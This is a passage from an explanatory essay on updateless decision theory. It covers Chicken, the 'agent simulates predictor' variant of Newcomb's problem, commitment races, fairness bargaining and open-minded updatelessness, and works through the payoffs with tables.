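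*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that players need to learn which equilibrium they are in. Most accounts of how they reach one rely on repeated play, either real or imagined. In fictitious play, the players imagine the rounds, and in each round both make the best reply to how often the other has chosen each act so far.

In Chicken, the result depends on the drivers' initial beliefs. If the first driver thinks the second will probably swerve, and the second thinks the first will probably dare, they settle at once on an equilibrium that favours the first. If both start out thinking the other is very slightly more likely to swerve, both dare in the first imagined round. Each then considers the other more likely to dare, so both swerve in the next round, and they can alternate like this forever. Each correctly believes that the other swerves half the time and expects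 to average 2, but they average only 1.5 because they always make the same choice.

According to the essay, imagined repetition also changes the game. A player who knows that her opponent is learning from the imagined rounds can use her moves in them to influence what he learns. The result is a repeated game with far more equilibria than the original, including some that are very bad for both players.

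### When better prediction earns less

In a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has a faster computer than the predictor and knows its program. The predictor forecasts her choice by reasoning about her code. Before choosing, she can run the predictor's program to learn its forecast.

Once an agent has run the predictor's program and knows the forecast, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor can foresee this 90% of the time, she averages $101,000. An agent who can't run the program and takes one box averages $900,000 against an equally accurate predictor.

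This resembles Transparent Newcomb, where a UDT agent wins the million by choosing a policy before looking in the boxes. But here the agent learns the forecast by calculating, and she also has to calculate to find the best policy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats thinking longer as a kind of updating, which UDT was supposed to avoid. The agent could choose a policy after a little thought, before she has worked out the forecast, but that policy would rest on hasty beliefs, and no known method guarantees that such beliefs will be good enough.

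*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent decides by proving statements about what each choice would earn. A commenter points out that the agent's proof system can't establish that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so someone might defend two-boxing. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing would earn nothing but not that it would earn the million.

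An agent with that much computing power could also do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecast. A weaker predictor can therefore be accurate only about agents who don't use their extra power this way. An agent who runs the program needs evidence that the predictor is accurate about agents like her, and its record with people who simply picked a box isn't such evidence.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related game that Vladimir Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can perfectly simulate the human, who can't simulate her but has heard that she is a very powerful predictor. He writes 9 because he expects her to foresee this and write 1, which she does.

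Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that her greater predictive power leaves her with the smaller share. This can happen even if her predictions are imperfect. Suppose she expects an even split and writes 5 whenever she fails to foresee a demand of 9. The human gets $5 for certain if he writes 5. If he writes 9, he gets $9 when she foresees it and nothing when she doesn't, so demanding 9 is better for him on average if she foresees it more than 5/9 of the time.

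*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a choice between claiming $1 and claiming $2 from a total of $3. Claiming $1 always succeeds, and claiming $2 succeeds if the other player foresees it and claims $1. Claiming $2 therefore pays more on average whenever the other player predicts with more than 50% accuracy. Commenters pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the outcome would be the same if the human player showed his number and left the room.

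That comparison suggests that the agent loses because the human knows she will make the best reply to whatever she foresees, rather than because of foresight itself. Suppose she could instead stand firm by writing 5 regardless, and that the human recognised whichever policy she had with probability q and made the best reply to it. She would average 5q by standing firm and 5 − 4q by giving way. If he recognised her policy 90% of the time, she would average $4.50 by standing firm and $1.40 by giving way. Standing firm is better if q is above 5/9, the same threshold as for the human's demand of 9.

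### Commitment races

If standing firm is advantageous, each player will want to do it before the other does. A commitment race is a situation in which each player has a reason to settle on a policy before learning, or even thinking about, what the other will do.

For example, suppose two updateless drivers are about to play Chicken. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has already committed to daring, and a 50% chance that the other will predict her policy perfectly and make the best reply. Committing to daring then has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2, while being ready to swerve has an expected value of 1, so both drivers commit and they crash.

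A driver who checked what the other had done could have swerved and got a payoff of 1. But if the other driver knew that she would check and then swerve, he would have more reason to commit to driving straight. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes an updateless agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. When two such agents meet, each wants to choose a policy that the other will have to respond to, so each has to choose early, with less information. A policy is also harder to choose than a single act, because it has to cover everything the other player might do.

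A popular suggestion is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough that they earn less than a fair demand would. In Slepnev's game, the agent could normally write 5 but, if she foresaw a demand of 9, write 1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. If she wrote 1 55% of the time, a demand of 9 would earn the human $4.95 on average, less than the $5 he could get by asking for half. Against a human who always demands 9, she would average $0.55 instead of the $1 she could get by always writing 1.

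DiGiovanni argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all other players adopt the same policy or choose the best reply to it. The agent has no guarantee of either. She avoids making her own policy depend on the other player's so that he can't exploit her, and he may reason the same way about her. Two players who both want to be fair may also disagree about what fairness requires. If one thinks he deserves $6 because he provided the money and the other insists on an even split, their demands add up to $11 and they get nothing.

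DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for players with different ideas of fairness. Each player starts with the division she considers fair. If the other player rejects it, she accepts a series of outcomes that get worse for both of them, but only slightly worse for him. For example, the payoffs might start at 100 each, then fall to 98 for her and 99 for him, then to 96 and 98. The players should eventually agree on an outcome that is wasteful but better than a fight. Neither player benefits from exaggerating what they consider fair, because demanding more lowers their own payoff.

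DiGiovanni objects that a player may refuse to take part. If he is confident that his opponent will back down to avoid a fight, he won't want a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful to her, since she might then demand more. She could promise not to demand more if he takes part, but to trust that promise he would have to believe a claim about what she would have demanded if he had refused.

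### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

A player who commits early may not have thought of every kind of opponent. Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for how she should respond when she discovers a possibility she had overlooked. Under this proposal, she works out what probability she should have given it at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under those corrected beliefs.

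Its proponents illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which Alice sees the other driver's move before making her own. She loses 10 points if they crash, 1 if she swerves after he drives straight, and none if she drives straight after he swerves. The other driver may be a "normal" predictor, who foresees her whole policy and makes the best reply to it, or a "crazy" one, who drives straight whatever her policy is.

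At first, Alice hasn't considered that a predictor might be crazy. She commits to daring no matter what she sees, because she expects a normal predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy.

If Alice keeps to her original commitment, she crashes. If she updates in the ordinary way, she swerves, because the predictor has already dared. An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have considered a crazy predictor before the game began. If that probability is w, she loses 10w points on average by always daring. If her policy is to swerve after the predictor dares, she loses 1 point, because a normal predictor will also dare against that policy. She should swerve if w is above 0.1.

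| Corrected starting probability of a crazy predictor | Average cost of always daring | Average cost of swerving if he dares | Open-minded advice after he dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | dare |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | either |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | swerve |

In the first row, she dares even though he has already dared and she will certainly crash. Open-minded updatelessness therefore lets her correct what she overlooked, but not abandon a good policy just because it has turned out badly this time.

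A normal predictor can exploit her in the last row. If he foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he will dare so that she thinks of them. Another version of the proposal lets her revise her policy only if nobody could take advantage of the change. This stops the normal predictor from exploiting her, but she keeps daring against crazy predictors, so she loses 2 points on average if they make up 20% of drivers. In some problems, no policy both avoids this kind of exploitation and is best according to her corrected beliefs.

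The proposal's supporters prefer the version that a normal predictor can exploit. They argue that Alice's late discovery of crazy predictors leaves her no worse off than if she had thought of them at the start, because she would then have chosen to swerve and normal predictors would have exploited her in the same way.

One critic replied that she could have set aside some probability at the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. Supporters agree that she could, and that this might prevent some rash commitments. But a general allowance for the unknown doesn't determine what she should do once she has identified a specific possibility.

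Another critic objected that the race moves to a different stage. A player could behave strangely on purpose so that the others, when they reconstruct their starting beliefs, take strange behaviour more seriously and then give in to it. Supporters answer that this tactic works only if it draws the others' attention to something they would have wanted to consider anyway.

That answer is convincing if Alice can separate what she should have believed beforehand from what she has just seen. A driver who pretends to be crazy gains nothing from her if she rightly concludes that crazy drivers were rarer than one in ten to begin with. But it is hard to estimate how common crazy drivers are while ignoring that one seems to be coming towards her, and she could give in to a bluff if her estimate is too high or crash if it is too low.

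### Does being updateless solve the problem?

DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness would prevent commitments made only for lack of thought. It doesn't help two players who have thought of everything relevant and still choose not to let their decisions depend on each other's demands. They still face simultaneous Chicken, where each should dare if she thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. They may also start from different beliefs, so even if each chooses the best policy given her own beliefs, the two policies can conflict.

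*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares UDT with moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. An updateless agent can coordinate with herself this way because all her possible selves share the same starting beliefs. Two separate agents each have their own starting beliefs, and neither can learn the other's without using information that her own veil excludes.

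Defenders rightly reply to critics that an updateless agent isn't afraid of information, since her policy can take account of whatever she learns. But she still has to decide which of the facts she learns should affect her choices. If she bases that decision on what she has learned, others can influence it by choosing what she learns, and if she bases it only on her starting beliefs, those beliefs may be wrong.

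Some people would have the agent update on what she works out by calculation but stay updateless about what she observes. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But she would lose in problems like "agent simulates predictor", where thinking further reveals the forecast. She might also meet opponents who are willing to commit before thinking and who would benefit from her willingness to think first.

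In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one reader argued that an updateless driver can deal with people who deliberately make themselves reckless. She should swerve for someone who was always going to drive straight, but crash into someone who became reckless because he expected her to swerve. If he foresees this, he will have no reason to become reckless, and the situation will never arise.

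The reader then described a program that swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve too. Another commenter asked what a human should do against a version of this program that can simulate him. The human should drive straight, because the program will predict this and swerve. To act as the first reader proposed, the program would have to avoid treating its own correct proof about the human as a fixed fact, and nobody knows how to build this into a general theory. Soares and Fallenstein identify a similar gap in how UDT handles players who model the agent imperfectly.

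Another commenter concluded that no player can be best at every multiplayer game, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. The game of Chicken supports this, since a driver who always dares does best among people who predict well and give way, and worst among drivers like herself.

### When a model is better than a discount

At least two explanations could account for the agent's opponents daring nine times in ten. The opponents may have predicted her choices with 90% accuracy and responded to what they expected, or 90% of drivers may dare out of habit. The two explanations fit her record equally well but lead to opposite advice.

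| Why most drivers dared | Payoff from swerving | Payoff from daring | Payoff from daring if a crash is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They predicted that she would swerve | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Habit | 1.2 | 0.4 | −8.6 |

With the usual payoffs, she should dare if she is more than 25% confident that the drivers were responding to her. If a crash is worth −10, the threshold rises to 87.5%. Her confidence works like the weight λ in a discounted forecast, but she applies it to a rule for how he responds rather than to a prediction of what he will do. Discounting the prediction would not have led her to dare at any weight.

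She can't learn which explanation is right from more observations of the same kind, because she has swerved every time. She would learn more by watching what the same drivers do when they meet someone who dares. If nine in ten swerve, they are probably responding to what they expect the other driver to do. If nine in ten still dare, she should ignore how they model her and forecast their behaviour directly, correcting for any overconfidence.

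Even if the drivers respond, she has to know what they base their predictions on. A driver who predicts from her past behaviour will expect her to swerve on the first day she dares. His 90% accuracy comes from occasions when she swerved, and he may be almost always wrong when she does something new. If he correctly predicts 90% of her swerves, daring has a higher expected payoff than swerving, with the usual payoffs, only if he would also foresee her daring more than 30% of the time. If a crash is worth −10, that threshold rises to 80%.

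She could meet this requirement by making her decision visible, for instance by telling the other driver or daring repeatedly until people expected it. This also gives a follower of CDT a reason to dare, because her announcement affects his prediction. But he may receive the message imperfectly, or may have announced the same thing himself.

A mistake about how the other player predicts her can therefore do more harm than a mistake in an ordinary forecast. If she thinks responsive drivers are 90% accurate when they are really 75% accurate, she is still right to dare with the usual payoffs. But if a crash is worth −10, daring earns her 0.5 on average, when swerving would earn her 1.5. And if she misjudges by one step how far ahead the other driver is thinking, she may dare because she expects him to swerve, when he is about to dare for the same reason.
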